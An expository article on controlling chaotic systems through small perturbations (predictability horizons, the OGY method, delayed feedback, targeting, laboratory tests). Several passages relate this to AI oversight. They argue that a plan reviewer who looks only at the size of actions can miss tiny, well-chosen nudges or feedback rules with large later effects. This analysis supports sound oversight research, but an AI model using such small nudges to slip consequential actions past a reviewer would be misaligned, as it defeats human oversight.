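# Controlling chaotic systems with small perturbations, and what it implies for reviewing plans

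## Sensitive dependence and the question it raises for reviewing plans

A chaotic system follows fixed rules and stays within bounds, yet almost every small difference in its state grows exponentially. The weather behaves this way, as do certain lasers, chemical reactions and electronic circuits. Physicists have worked on controlling such systems since about 1990. *The control of chaos* (Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues, 2000), a long review of the field, describes the aim as applying a tiny perturbation to make a chaotic system stand still, repeat a cycle or follow a desired irregular path. A nudge is a deliberate perturbation that is small compared with the system's normal variation. Nudges work because small differences grow, and the operator must pick the right one.

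The same fact raises a question about oversight. Suppose one system, the planner, proposes a plan, and a person or a second system, the reviewer, must approve it before anyone carries it out. A reviewer with limited time will look hardest at the large actions, which is sensible as long as small actions have small effects. If tiny inputs can have large effects, can the reviewer trust that a small action is harmless? The answer depends largely on what the planner knows about the system it acts on, and explaining why requires some of the mathematics of how errors grow.

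### Lorenz's discovery and the doubling map

The modern study of chaos starts with Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT. According to Science News' *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years*, Lorenz was feeding a forecasting program with numbers from a printout that gave only three digits, so that .506127 became .506. The new forecast differed dramatically from the one he had made with all six digits, although he had changed the number by only about one part in four thousand. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, then gave the general argument. If a system has fixed rules, stays within bounds and never settles into repetition, then its path is unstable once any start-up effects have died away, and two states that differ imperceptibly may end up far apart. This is sensitive dependence. (Lorenz did not call it chaos. That word became common only after a 1975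 paper by the mathematicians Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke.)

The simplest example is the doubling map, which acts on a single number, x, between 0 and 1. Each step doubles x and drops the whole-number part, so 0.3 becomes 0.6, and 0.6 becomes 1.2, which is cut to 0.2. The rule involves no randomness, so anyone who has the exact starting value can compute every later state.

The problem is the word "exact". In binary, x is a string of zeros and ones after the point. Doubling x moves the point one place to the right, and dropping the whole number deletes the digit that crossed it. The first remaining digit shows whether the new x lies in the lower half of the range (0) or the upper half (1). Each step therefore reveals one more binary digit of the starting value, and the state a hundred steps from now depends entirely on the digits that are now after the hundredth place.

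Suppose an observer knows the starting value to within one part in ten thousand. The error starts at 0.0001 and doubles at each step. After 13 steps it is 0.82, which is most of the range, and after 14 the observer cannot rule out any value. Counting digits gives the same result, because a measurement this precise fixes a little over 13 binary digits and each step uses up one.

### The predictability horizon

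In the doubling map errors grow by exactly the same factor everywhere. In most systems the factor varies from place to place, so physicists use an average. The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, is the average exponential rate at which nearby states separate: a small initial difference d₀ becomes, after a time t, roughly

d(t) ≈ d₀ · e^(λt)

If λ is positive, small differences grow. For the doubling map, λ is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69 per step. A small difference grows by a factor of about 2.7 over the Lyapunov time, 1/λ.

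A forecaster can turn this around. Decide how large an error D is tolerable, ask when the initial error will have grown to that size, and take logarithms. Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, in *Predictability*, a review of the mathematics of forecasting, give the result as

T ≈ (1/λ) · ln(D / d₀)

If D is as large as the system's ordinary range of variation, then T is the predictability horizon, the time after which a forecast is no better than a guess based on long-run averages. For the doubling map with d₀ = 0.0001 and D = 1, the formula gives 1.44 × 9.21, or about 13.3 steps, which agrees with the count above.

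The initial error is inside a logarithm in this formula, so improving the data adds to the horizon rather than multiplying it. Measuring ten times more precisely extends the horizon by 3.3 steps of the doubling map, whatever the precision was before. Measuring ten thousand times more precisely, which might take decades of laboratory work, moves the horizon from 13 steps to about 27. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) call these "logarithmic returns" and conclude that chaos sets an upper limit on what any intelligence, however capable, can predict.

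More importantly for a reviewer, the formula also gives the smallest disturbance that can produce an effect of size D after a time T. This disturbance is about D · e^(−λT), so it shrinks exponentially as the lead time grows. In the doubling map, moving the state by half its range takes a change of a quarter of the range if made one step ahead, but only about one part in two million if made twenty steps ahead. However small an action is, it can therefore matter if it comes early enough.

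The formula is an approximation, and in some systems a poor one. *Predictability in Systems with Many Characteristic Times*, a study of turbulence, calls it only "a first rough answer". The Lyapunov exponent is an average, so the real horizon is longer from some starting states and shorter from others. In a system with fast and slow parts, the horizon may be unrelated to the exponent. The atmosphere is the standard example. In *Predictability*, the text of a talk, Lorenz (1972) reported that errors in the broad pattern of the weather double in about three days, so halving them would extend the forecast by about three days. But errors in the positions of individual clouds double within hours and then spread into the broad pattern, though he considered this last result less firmly established. Halving those errors, which he called "a formidable task", would extend the forecast by hours or less.

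Errors in the model matter as well as errors in the data. *Study showing how small errors in observations and models can impact predictability*, from the US ocean and weather agency NOAA, examines the logistic map, another one-number system, whose behaviour depends on a single fixed parameter. If forecasters know the parameter perfectly, better starting data extends the forecast horizon indefinitely, as the formula predicts. If they have the parameter even slightly wrong, this abruptly stops being true. A planner who wants to look far ahead therefore needs both a very good measurement and a very good model.

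### Attractors and unstable periodic orbits

Growth of errors does not by itself make a system chaotic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) gives the example of a rule that multiplies a number by 1.1 at every step. Starting from 0.5, the number keeps growing, and so do small differences, but the system is not chaotic because nothing limits how far the state can go. In a chaotic system, one mechanism stretches small differences while another folds the result back into a confined region. In the doubling map, doubling does the stretching, and dropping the whole-number part brings the state back between 0 and 1.

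Many systems that lose energy, to friction for example, settle into one part of that region. The set of states such a system keeps visiting is its attractor. Lorenz found one in 1963 in three equations for a layer of fluid warmed from below. Whatever state he started from, the solution soon moved onto what looked like a pair of thin surfaces, where it circled one of two centres for a while, crossed to the other, and crossed back at irregular intervals. He calculated that any block of starting states shrinks to about 0.00007 of its volume during a typical circuit. The block also lengthens in one direction as it shrinks, so two states inside it can still move apart. Systems that lose no energy, such as a spacecraft coasting under gravity, can also be chaotic, but they have no attractor.

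Attractors have an inner structure that makes control possible. If the doubling map starts at exactly 0.2, it runs through 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6, returns to 0.2, and repeats this cycle for ever. If it starts at 0.2001, it follows almost the same path at first. The exact path is back at 0.2 every four steps, but this one is at 0.2016 after four steps, 0.2256 after eight and 0.6096 after twelve, by which point the two paths are far apart. The cycle is an unstable periodic orbit, a repeating path that the system would follow for ever if it were exactly on it but leaves after any disturbance.

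Lorenz's fluid equations have such orbits as well. He recorded the successive peaks of one variable and worked out that a peak of about 398, in the units of his printout, should repeat indefinitely. At one point his solution came close to this value, and the peaks then ran 397, 399, 394, 405, 384 and 443. The solution stayed near the repeating orbit for a few circuits, then moved away from it at an increasing rate.

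A chaotic attractor contains infinitely many of these orbits, and a typical path on it eventually passes close to every one. In the doubling map, x is within about one part in a thousand of a point on the 0.2 cycle when its next ten binary digits match that point's. In the digits of a typical number, any particular string of ten turns up about once in a thousand steps. An operator who wants the system on a particular cycle can therefore wait until it comes near and then apply small corrections. This is the idea behind the OGY method, named after Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke.

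### Changing an outcome and choosing one

Sensitive dependence is popularly called the butterfly effect, after the title of Lorenz's 1972 talk, which asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. *Sea gulls, butterflies, and grasshoppers* (Hilborn, 2004) attributes the title to Philip Merilees, who organised the session while Lorenz was abroad. Merilees knew that Lorenz had earlier written of a sea gull, and he liked the alliteration. The image has probably done some harm, because it suggests that the butterfly in some sense controls the tornado.

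Lorenz immediately tried to prevent this reading. He pointed out that if one flap can help to cause a tornado, so can every other flap by that butterfly and by millions of others. And if a flap can cause a tornado, it can equally well prevent one. He proposed that over the years tiny disturbances don't change how often tornadoes occur, and at most change their order. He left the question in the title open, because a butterfly's influence might spread only through turbulent air and might never cross the equator.

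Changing an outcome is much easier than choosing it, as the doubling map shows. Adding 1/16,384 (about 0.00006) to the starting value always puts the state in the opposite half of the range thirteen steps later. But someone who wants the state to be in the upper half at that step gains nothing by always adding the number, because half the time the state would have been there anyway and the addition moves it out. This succeeds half the time, as does doing nothing. To do better, the person must know the starting value about as finely as the size of the nudge, to its fourteenth binary digit, and add the number only when that digit is 0.

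Controlling a chaotic system therefore takes less force but more information. Boccaletti and colleagues stress that without chaos, producing a desired behaviour generally takes perturbations about as large as the system's own motion. In a chaotic system, a well-chosen tiny perturbation can steer the state to any desired point on the attractor. In *Controlling Chaos*, Ott and Spano (1995) call it a paradox that the sensitivity which rules out long-range prediction also permits control by tiny perturbations.

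Lorenz's symmetry between causing and preventing tornadoes depends on butterflies flapping their wings without regard to the state of the atmosphere. An operator who observes a chaotic system and acts according to its state can make some outcomes much more common than they would otherwise be, as anyone does who holds such a system on a single cycle. A reviewer therefore has reason to worry when somebody has chosen an action for its later effects and knows enough to choose it well. The fact that an action affects a chaotic system is not in itself evidence of danger, because almost every action does, including rejecting the plan.

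### Fixed plans, feedback plans and the reviewer

How much knowledge a plan requires depends on its form. A fixed plan, which engineers call open-loop control, is a list of actions settled in advance. A feedback plan, or closed-loop control, is a rule for choosing each action based on what the operator has just observed.

Suppose an operator wants to keep the doubling map on the 0.2 cycle and can measure x to within 0.001. With a fixed plan, the operator measures and corrects x only once. The remaining error of up to 0.001 doubles at every step, so within ten steps the state could be anywhere. With a feedback plan, the operator measures x at every step and moves it back to where the cycle should be. The remaining error is again at most 0.001, it grows to at most 0.002 before the next correction, and no correction needs to exceed 0.003. The operator can continue this indefinitely with the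 same instrument. A fixed plan to steer a chaotic system must therefore fit inside the predictability horizon, but a feedback plan can continue past it as long as the operator keeps observing the system.

The difference matters for AI oversight, because many safety proposals separate proposing, reviewing and executing plans. They do so because developers cannot yet verify that a very capable system has the goals they intended, or that it will not make a serious mistake. A plan that has not been executed has changed nothing outside the review, so a reviewer who rejects a bad one loses only some time. The separation helps only to the extent that the reviewer can tell a bad plan from a good one.

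A reviewer can read every action in a fixed plan before any of them happens, without necessarily knowing what they will lead to. With a feedback plan, the reviewer approves a rule for choosing nudges. The rule depends on observations that nobody has made yet, so the reviewer can't read the nudges in advance.

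## Holding a chaotic system on a chosen orbit

*Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) introduced the OGY method, a feedback plan for getting regular behaviour out of a chaotic system when the operator cannot rebuild it and can only make small changes to one adjustable parameter, such as the voltage that drives a circuit. The operator chooses the unstable periodic orbit that gives the best performance, waits until the system comes close to it, and then adjusts the parameter slightly at each cycle to keep the system there.

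### Finding the orbit in the data

The operator can work from a long enough record of one measured quantity, without knowing the system's equations. A single reading rarely determines the state. For example, a pendulum's position does not show which way it is swinging, but two positions a moment apart do. The operator therefore describes the state by the present reading and one or more earlier readings, taken at fixed delays.

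The next step is to look at the system only once per cycle, when its path crosses a chosen surface. This turns the continuous path into a list of points, and the system's behaviour into a rule that takes each point to the next, much like the doubling map. An orbit that closes after one circuit appears as a fixed point, which the rule sends back to itself. An orbit that closes after two circuits appears as two points that the system visits in turn.

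Caltech's lecture notes *Controlling Chaos* (2000) explain how to find these points. The operator searches the record for states that nearly repeat one step later, because these lie close to a fixed point. Each time the system passes near that point, the operator notes its next few positions, then fits one linear rule to all of these passages. The fitted rule gives the precise location of the fixed point and the way small deviations from it behave.

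In the case that Ott, Grebogi and Yorke treat, the fixed point is like the middle of a saddle. A ball placed a little forward or back rolls towards the middle, and a ball placed a little to one side rolls off. Each step multiplies a deviation along the stable direction by λs, whose size is less than 1, and a deviation along the unstable direction by λu, whose size is greater than 1. Either factor can be negative, in which case the state jumps from one side of the fixed point to the other. Finally, the operator changes the parameter slightly, repeats the search and measures how far the fixed point has moved.

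### The control law

Let u be the part of the deviation that lies along the unstable direction, and let g be the distance that the fixed point moves along that direction when the parameter changes by one unit. The rest of the deviation can be ignored, because it dies away by itself. If the operator changes the parameter by δp for a single step, the deviation at the next step is

u(next) = λu · u − (λu − 1) · g · δp

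The first term is the growth that would have happened anyway, and the second is the effect of the nudge. The operator wants the next deviation to be zero, which gives

δp = [λu / (λu − 1)] · (u / g)

The operator measures how far the system has strayed from the orbit in the unstable direction, multiplies that by a constant worked out beforehand, and changes the parameter by the result for one step. The system then lands on the stable direction and approaches the orbit on its own. In practice it never lands there exactly, because the linear rule is only an approximation and the system is noisy, so the operator measures and corrects at every step. If the formula gives a larger change than the operator allows, the operator leaves the parameter at its normal value and waits for the system to wander back near the orbit.

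The law fails when g is close to zero. Changing the parameter then moves the fixed point almost entirely along the stable direction, so the formula gives a very large nudge. Boccaletti and colleagues conclude that small perturbations cannot control such a point. A smaller complication arises when the operator builds the state from delayed readings. Some of those readings date from before the latest nudge, so the next state depends on the previous nudge as well as the present one, and the law needs an extra term.

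According to the Caltech notes, standard linear control theory covers the whole calculation near the orbit, and it is of secondary importance that the system is chaotic. The same theory shows that adjusting a single parameter is usually enough, even when the orbit has several unstable directions. Boccaletti and colleagues illustrate this with a model of two hinged rods that receive regular kicks. The system has four variables, and small differences grow in two independent directions. By changing only the strength of the kicks, by at most about a tenth, the operator can hold the rods at one of the attractor's 32 unstable fixed points, release them, and later hold them at another.

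Because the system is chaotic, there are many orbits to choose from, and the system will eventually come close to the chosen one.

### An example with one variable

The logistic map shows the method at its simplest. The state x is a number between 0 and 1, and the rule for the next state is

x(next) = r · x · (1 − x)

where r is the parameter. At r = 3.8 the map is chaotic. It has an unstable fixed point at 0.7368, where the local slope is −1.8, so a small deviation grows by a factor of 1.8 at each step and changes sign. There is only one direction here, the unstable one. Raising r by 0.1 raises the next state by about 0.019. To cancel a deviation, the operator must therefore change r by about 9.3 times its size.

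Suppose the state arrives at 0.7468, which is 0.01 too high. Without a correction, it would be 0.018 too low at the next step. The control law raises r by 0.093, or 2.4 per cent, for one step. The next state is then only 0.0008 too low, an error that comes from the linear approximation. The next correction lowers r by 0.0077, and the one after that is about 0.00005. If the state had arrived only 0.001 away from the fixed point, the first correction would have been about 0.0093.

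Once the method has taken hold, the nudges shrink almost to nothing, but they are still needed. If the operator stopped after the second correction, the remaining deviation of about six parts in a million would grow to a tenth of the whole range in some seventeen steps, and the chaos would return. A reviewer who looked only at the size of the nudges would find least to object to when the operator's control was most complete. The rule for choosing the nudges is more informative, since it contains the location of the orbit the operator is aiming for.

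The same map also has an orbit of period two, which alternates between 0.3737 and 0.8894. The operator can hold the system on this orbit instead, using a separate constant for each point. A deviation of 0.001 requires a change in r of 0.030 at the upper point but only 0.004 at the lower point, because the slope there is much gentler and r has more influence on the next state. To switch orbits, the operator stops correcting, lets the state drift away, and starts again with the new constants when the state comes near the new orbit.

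### How long the operator has to wait

With smaller nudges, the operator must wait for the system to come closer to the chosen orbit before acting. In the logistic map, a limit of 0.093 on changes in r means that the operator can act only when x is within 0.01 of the fixed point. If x were spread evenly over its range, from about 0.18 to 0.95, it would fall in that window about once in 38 steps. With a limit of 0.0093, the window is ten times narrower and the wait ten times longer. In the real map x is not spread evenly, so the wait differs from 38 steps, but it still grows in the same proportion.

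When there are two directions, one unstable and one stable, the wait grows faster than this. The derivation by Ott, Grebogi and Yorke begins with the size of the region in which control succeeds. Its width in the unstable direction is proportional to p, the largest nudge the operator allows. The region is also limited in the stable direction, even though deviations there die away, because a large deviation brings in the curvature that the linear rule leaves out. This curvature pushes the next state off target by an amount proportional to the square of the deviation. To keep that error within the controllable width, the deviation in the stable direction must be smaller than a constant times the square root of p.

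The average wait is the inverse of the chance that the system falls in this region at each step. In the unstable direction the attractor is smooth, so the chance is proportional to the region's width. In the stable direction the attractor consists of many thin layers with gaps between them, and the chance is proportional to the region's length raised to a power d less than 1.

One can find d by following a small rectangle around the fixed point for one step. The step stretches the rectangle by |λu| in one direction and shrinks it by |λs| in the other. Every visit to the old rectangle leads to a visit to the new one, so both have the same share of visits. Hence |λu| · |λs|^d = 1, and

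d = ln|λu| / ln(1/|λs|)

The chance of falling in the region is therefore proportional to p · (√p)^d, and

average wait ∝ p^(−γ), with γ = 1 + ½ · ln|λu| / ln(1/|λs|)

The wait also depends on the shape of the region in which the operator acts. If the operator acts only when the system is inside a small circle around the fixed point, the exponent rises to 1 + d and the waits get longer, because the circle excludes states that the operator could have controlled.

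Ott, Grebogi and Yorke tested this on the Hénon map, a standard two-variable example:

x(next) = A − x² + 0.3y, y(next) = x

They set A to 1.4 and let the operator vary it slightly. The fixed point is at x = y = 0.884, with λu = −1.92 and λs = 0.156, and the control law changes A by 1.92 times the deviation in x minus 0.3 times the deviation in y. These values give γ = 1.18, so making the largest allowed nudge ten times smaller should make the average wait for the state to settle near the fixed point about fifteen times longer. To test this, they took 128 random starting states, ran the map without control until the states had spread over the attractor, then switched the control on and counted the steps until each one settled. They repeated this for a wide range of limits on the nudge. The average waits followed the predicted law well, with visible scatter that they attributed to the attractor's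 layered structure.

These are averages. Individual waits follow an exponential distribution, so about one in twenty lasts more than three times the average. Targeting, which uses nudges to steer the system to the orbit, can shorten the wait by orders of magnitude.

### Noise and bursts

Random disturbances push the system off target at every step. If they are always smaller than the width of the controllable region in the unstable direction, the operator never loses the orbit. If larger disturbances are possible but rare, the operator holds the system for long stretches until one pushes it out of the region. The system then wanders chaotically until it happens to come back. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke consider the method effective when the controlled stretches are much longer than the waits between them.

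They showed such bursts in the Hénon map with A = 1.29 and a limit of 0.2 on changes in A. They added normally distributed noise to each variable at every step, with a standard deviation of 0.035 in one run and 0.038 in another. Both are about one per cent of the range of x. Over 1,500 steps, x stayed near the fixed point except for occasional bursts, which were less frequent in the run with less noise.

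Their formulas show that failures become much more frequent as the noise level rises. A kick throws the system off the orbit only if it exceeds a fixed threshold. That happens about once in twelve million steps at a standard deviation of 0.02, once in 460 at 0.035, and once in 210 at 0.038. Going from 0.035 to 0.038 adds less than a tenth more noise but halves the time between failures. A small change in laboratory noise can therefore make the difference between a method that barely works and one that practically never fails.

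### Delayed feedback

The OGY method requires a computer that follows the state, and it corrects only once per cycle. The physicist Kestutis Pyragas regarded both as drawbacks. An orbit that is very unstable can throw the system out between one correction and the next, and rare corrections leave room for bursts. Pyragas (1992), in *Continuous control of chaos by self-controlling feedback*, proposed a correction that acts all the time and needs almost no knowledge of the system. The operator measures one variable, y, and feeds back a signal

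F(t) = K · [y(t − τ) − y(t)]

where τ is a fixed delay and K sets the strength. If τ equals the period of an unstable periodic orbit, then on that orbit y(t) and y(t − τ) are the same, and the signal is zero. The feedback therefore leaves the orbit unchanged, and with a suitable K it makes the orbit stable. An experimenter needs only a delay line, a device that stores a signal and releases it later.

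Pyragas demonstrated this on computer models, chiefly the Rössler system, a set of three equations often used as a test case for chaos. With a delay of 17.5 time units and K = 0.2, the system settled on an orbit that closes after three circuits. He also varied the delay and found that, once the system had settled, the feedback signal almost vanished when the delay matched the period of an unstable orbit, about 5.9 units for the shortest and 11.75 for the next. An experimenter who does not know the period can therefore look for it by adjusting the delay until the signal nearly disappears.

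The method has limits, several of which Pyragas reported himself. K must lie within a fairly narrow range. If it is too small, the feedback cannot overcome the instability, and if it is too large, the variable that receives the feedback changes too quickly for the others to follow. With the wrong delay, the system may remain chaotic or settle on an orbit that did not exist before and takes a large signal to maintain. For some delays, the result depends on the starting state. Pyragas removed this dependence by capping the signal, but a capped signal can only capture the system when it comes close to the orbit, so there is again a wait before control begins.

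Pyragas tested the effect of noise on a variant in which an external oscillator generates a copy of the desired orbit and the feedback pulls the system towards the copy. Noise blurred the orbit and made the corrections larger but caused no bursts. These tests did not show that delayed feedback itself resists noise. Preparing the copy also takes the same analysis of recorded data that the OGY method requires.

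A more basic limit follows from the fact that delayed feedback compares the system with its own past, which is not quite the orbit while the system is still settling. Take a map with one variable and a fixed point where the slope is s. If e(n) is the deviation at step n, then

e(n+1) = s · e(n) + K · [e(n−1) − e(n)]

Suppose the deviation changes by a constant factor m at each step. Substituting gives m² − (s − K) · m − K = 0. At m = 1 the left side equals 1 − s, whatever the value of K. If s is greater than 1, the left side is negative at m = 1 and positive for very large m, so it must be zero for some m above 1. Some deviation therefore keeps growing, and no choice of K can prevent this. If s is below −1, deviations alternate from side to side, so successive states are far apart and the feedback signal is strong. For the logistic map at r = 3.8, where the slope is −1.8, any K between −1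 and −0.4 works.

A similar result applies to continuous systems whose rules change with time, such as those driven by an external clock. Delayed feedback cannot stabilise an orbit in these systems if an odd number of the factors by which small deviations grow over one trip round the orbit are real and greater than 1. Physicists call this the odd-number limitation, and for years many believed that it held for all systems. Fiedler, Flunkert and colleagues (2006), in *Refuting the odd number limitation of time-delayed feedback control*, gave a counterexample, an orbit with one such factor that delayed feedback does stabilise. Von Loewenich, Benner and Just (2010), in *Experimental verification of Pyragas-Schöll-Fiedler control*, then overcame the limitation in the laboratory. According to *Geometric invariance of determining and resonating centers* (2021), the 1997 proof was correct, but only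 for systems whose rules change with time. The paper adds that general conditions for success are hard to find because the state of a system with a delay includes a continuous stretch of its past. An operator can therefore try delayed feedback with very little knowledge of the system, but will often not know in advance whether it will work.

### The magnetic ribbon and other devices

Ditto, Rauseo and Spano carried out the first laboratory test of the OGY method in 1990, the year it was proposed. According to Boccaletti and colleagues, they used a strip of magnetoelastic metal, which becomes much stiffer or softer when a magnetic field changes slightly. The strip was 100 mm long, 3 mm wide and 0.025 mm thick. They clamped the lowest 35 mm and let the rest sway. Three sets of coils at right angles cancelled the Earth's magnetic field, which would otherwise have swamped the one they meant to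 control. They then applied a steady field of 0.112 oersted and one of 2.05 oersted that oscillated 0.85 times a second, and the strip swayed chaotically.

An optical sensor near the base recorded the ribbon's position once per cycle of the oscillating field. The experimenters had no equations for the ribbon. They plotted each of 2,350 readings against the one before it and looked for points where the two were equal to within the sensor's error of 0.005 volts. These points marked the orbit that closes after one cycle. The experimenters measured the orbit's directions from the same data, then slightly changed the steady field, which served as the control parameter, to see how the fixed point moved. The computer worked out each correction in about a thousandth of a cycle.

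The experimenters held the ribbon on the one-cycle orbit for more than 200,000 cycles, or about 64 hours, with perturbations of at most 9 per cent. They also held it on the two-cycle orbit under the same limit and could switch between the two at will. The length of the run is impressive because it far exceeded the time over which the ribbon's motion could be predicted. The measurements were imperfect and the laboratory was noisy, so the method evidently tolerates some error in the operator's knowledge of the system.

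Faster devices leave less time for calculation than a ribbon that sways about once a second, so experimenters simplified the rule. Hunt measured each peak in the current of a chaotic diode circuit. When a peak fell inside a chosen window, the circuit applied a brief correction proportional to the peak's distance from the desired value. Corrections of about 0.5 per cent held the simpler orbits. Allowing corrections of about 10 per cent also let him hold orbits more than twenty times as long as the basic oscillation, but corrections that large visibly shifted the orbits from their natural positions. Bielawski and colleagues later applied delayed feedback to much the same circuit at about 10 million oscillations per second.

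Roy's group used a version of Hunt's rule on an irregularly fluctuating laser that turns infrared light into green. They made brief changes to the current in the diodes that power it, in proportion to the difference between the laser's brightness and a reference level. When the laser produced little green light, changes of a few per cent were enough to hold several different periodic orbits. When it produced a lot, they got a steady output instead, but lost it whenever they changed the power. Later work overcame this by adjusting the control as conditions drifted. Showalter's group controlled a chemical reaction in a stirred tank by varying the inflow of two of the ingredients. In the same setup, they held one orbit for 1,700 seconds and, after a break, an orbit of twice the period for 2,100 seconds.

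Boccaletti and colleagues also describe an approach that doesn't involve observing the state. Before the OGY method, Lima and Pettini had suggested that a weak periodic signal might make a chaotic system periodic. Azevedo and Rezende tried this on magnetic waves in a crystal. They added an oscillating magnetic field about ten thousand times weaker than the steady one and scanned through frequencies until they found some that made the motion regular. This fixed plan keeps working far past the predictability horizon because it changes the system's rules slightly, making a regular motion stable, and doesn't aim for a particular state at a particular time. The horizon therefore limits fixed plans that must steer from one state to the next, but not fixed plans that change how the system behaves in general. A reviewer could read Azevedo and Rezende's whole plan in advance, since it consists of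 one frequency and one strength, but would still have needed the experiment to learn what it does.

### Why a non-chaotic system offers less choice

Without chaos, small changes to r give an operator of the logistic map less choice of behavior. At r = 2.8 the map is not chaotic, and every starting value strictly between 0 and 1 leads to a stable fixed point at 0.643. If the operator raises r by 0.093 and keeps it there, the fixed point moves to 0.654. If the operator instead raises and lowers r by 0.093 on alternate steps, the state swings between about 0.55 and 0.72, but only for as long as the full changes continue. At r = 3.8, where the map is chaotic, the same limit on changes to r lets the operator choose the fixed point at 0.7368, the orbit that alternates between 0.3737 and 0.8894, or many others. Once the state is on the chosen orbit, holding it there takes almost no change to r.

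The non-chaotic map contains only one lasting behaviour, and small changes in r can only push the state a little way from it. To get anything else, the operator must change r by a large amount, just as someone could remove the chaos at r = 3.8 by lowering r to 2.0. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke suggested that engineers might deliberately build chaos into a device that has to serve several uses. The operator could then switch between uses by changing the programme of small nudges, where a non-chaotic design might need a separate device for each.

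## Steering a chaotic system to a chosen state

The OGY method lets the operator choose which orbit the system will follow, but the operator must wait until the system happens to come near it. Targeting shortens this wait by using nudges to bring the system to the chosen state. *Using chaos to direct trajectories to targets* (Shinbrot, Ott and colleagues, 1990) introduced targeting later in the same year as the OGY method.

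### Finding the right nudge

Suppose an operator may change one parameter by a few per cent for a single step. Each permitted change leads to a slightly different next state, and together these states form a short interval. The system stretches this interval at every step until it is about as long as the attractor, and by then one of the states in it lies at the target. The operator works out beforehand which parameter change leads there and makes that change.

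Bollt's doctoral thesis, *Controlling Chaos, Targeting, and Transport* (1995), explains this with an example from the logistic map. The parameter r is normally 3.9, the state starts at 0.4, and the operator wants to move it to 0.8. If r can take any value from 3.8 to 4.0 for one step, the next state can be anywhere from 0.912 to 0.960. The operator then returns r to 3.9 and keeps it there. The possible states range from 0.15 to 0.31 after the second step and from 0.50 to 0.84 after the third, which includes the target. The value that leads to 0.8 is r = 3.8319, so a single change of less than 2 per cent is enough. Without it, the state after three steps would have been 0.698.

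The doubling map makes the arithmetic simpler, because it doubles every small difference at every step. If the operator adds a nudge δ to the starting value, the state twenty steps later moves by 2^20 · δ. Let x(20) be the state that the system would have reached at step 20 without a nudge, and let b be the state that the operator wants instead. The right nudge is

δ = (b − x(20)) / 2^20

Both b and x(20) lie between 0 and 1, so they differ by less than 1 and the nudge is always smaller than 2^−20, or about one part in a million. A nudge this small can put the system in any state at step 20, provided the operator knows the starting value to a precision finer than 2^−20.

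For example, a system that starts at 0.3 is at 0.8 on step 20. To have it at 0.5 instead, the operator lowers the starting value by 0.3 / 2^20, to about 0.29999971, and to have it at 0.1, to about 0.29999933. Each change keeps roughly the first twenty binary digits of the starting value and replaces the rest with the digits of the target. The map then moves the target's digits one place closer to the front at each step.

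### Why the time grows so slowly

The same calculation shows how long targeting takes. Let p be the largest permitted nudge, as a fraction of the range of the system's states. The possible states spread over the whole range when p · e^(λT) reaches about 1, where λ is the Lyapunov exponent, so

T ≈ (1/λ) · ln(1/p)

This is the formula for the predictability horizon, with the size of the nudge in place of the measurement error. An operator who can apply a nudge of size p, and who knows the state much more precisely than p, can steer the system anywhere in the time it takes a forecaster with error p to lose track of it entirely. In the doubling map, making the nudge a thousand times smaller adds only ten steps.

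Waiting for the system to approach the chosen state on its own takes much longer than targeting. Suppose the operator's nudges can catch the doubling map only inside a window around that state, one millionth of the range wide. Left alone, the map enters the window about once in a million steps, whereas targeting brings it there in 20 with a nudge as small as the window is wide. If the nudge and the window are both a thousand times smaller, waiting takes about a billion steps and targeting takes 30.

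With several variables the difference is greater, because all of them must have nearly the right values at once. Macau and Grebogi (2008), in a handbook chapter on chaos control, give the typical unaided wait to reach a target region of width ε as proportional to ε^(−D), where D is the dimension of the attractor near the target. For an attractor of dimension 2, a target ten times narrower takes a hundred times longer to reach. With targeting, the time typically grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

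The right nudge is also harder to find when the system has several variables. Changing one parameter produces a line of possible states, and a line must become very long before it passes close to every point of a surface. The operator can shorten the search by working from both ends, calculating the future of the line and the past of the target region. Running the system backwards stretches the region into a long, thin strip along the direction in which the system normally contracts. The line and the strip soon cross, and the crossing point lies on a path from the start to the target. The line's half of the path takes a time proportional to log(1/p), and the strip's half takes a time proportional to log(1/ε).

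The search itself can take a lot of computation. An operator who tries many evenly spaced nudges needs to space them so finely that their paths are still close together when they reach the target. Bollt points out that the number of trials therefore grows exponentially with the length of the path. In one of his examples, small differences grow by a factor of about 1.2 per step, so a path of 131 steps would require around ten billion trials. The system reaches the target sooner partly because the operator does computation beforehand.

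### Tests on a ribbon and on models

*Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the "butterfly effect") to direct trajectories* (Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues, 1992) reports the first laboratory test of targeting, on a magnetoelastic ribbon like the one Ditto, Rauseo and Spano had used to test the OGY method. According to Bollt, the team built a one-variable model of the ribbon from its recorded motion and used it to choose the nudges. The ribbon typically took about 500 cycles to reach the chosen state without targeting, and 20 on average with it.

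Noise and model errors were unavoidable in this experiment and could have made a single nudge miss the target. The experimenters therefore used feedback, choosing a new nudge at each step based on where the ribbon had actually gone. The final error then comes mainly from the last few steps. Shinbrot, Ott and colleagues (1992) also described a particularly simple version for systems that behave almost like a one-variable map, and showed that it works despite noise.

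Kostelich, Grebogi and colleagues (1993) extended targeting to the double rotor, the four-variable model of two kicked rods that the OGY method can also control. Its attractor has a dimension of 2.8, and their target region was one ten-thousandth of a unit across. They estimated that the rods would take roughly 10^11 steps to reach it unaided, which is consistent with the waiting-time law's figure of about 10,000^2.8. At one kick a second, that would take more than 3,000 years. With targeting, the rods reached the region in 35 steps on average, using only very small changes to one parameter.

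Searching for the best path from each starting state would have been impractical with four variables, so they built a tree of recorded paths, which Bollt describes. They first recorded a path of 20 steps that ended at the target, then other 20-step paths that each ended close to some point on the first, and then a third set that ended close to points on the second set. The tree had about 500 paths and 10,000 points. The operator let the rods move freely until they came within 0.05 of any point on the tree, then used small changes of the parameter to keep them on the recorded path. From there the target was at most 60 steps away. The operator still has to wait, but only until the system comes near one of the 10,000 points, and the windows around these points are much wider than the window around the target.

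In another test on the same rods, targeting moved the system from one unstable periodic orbit to another in as few as 12 steps on average, while an unaided path typically needed 10,000 or more. The unaided times in the two tests differ so much because the wait grows steeply as the target shrinks. If the law with dimension 2.8 holds in this test too, an unaided path would take about 10,000 steps to reach a target 0.04 units across.

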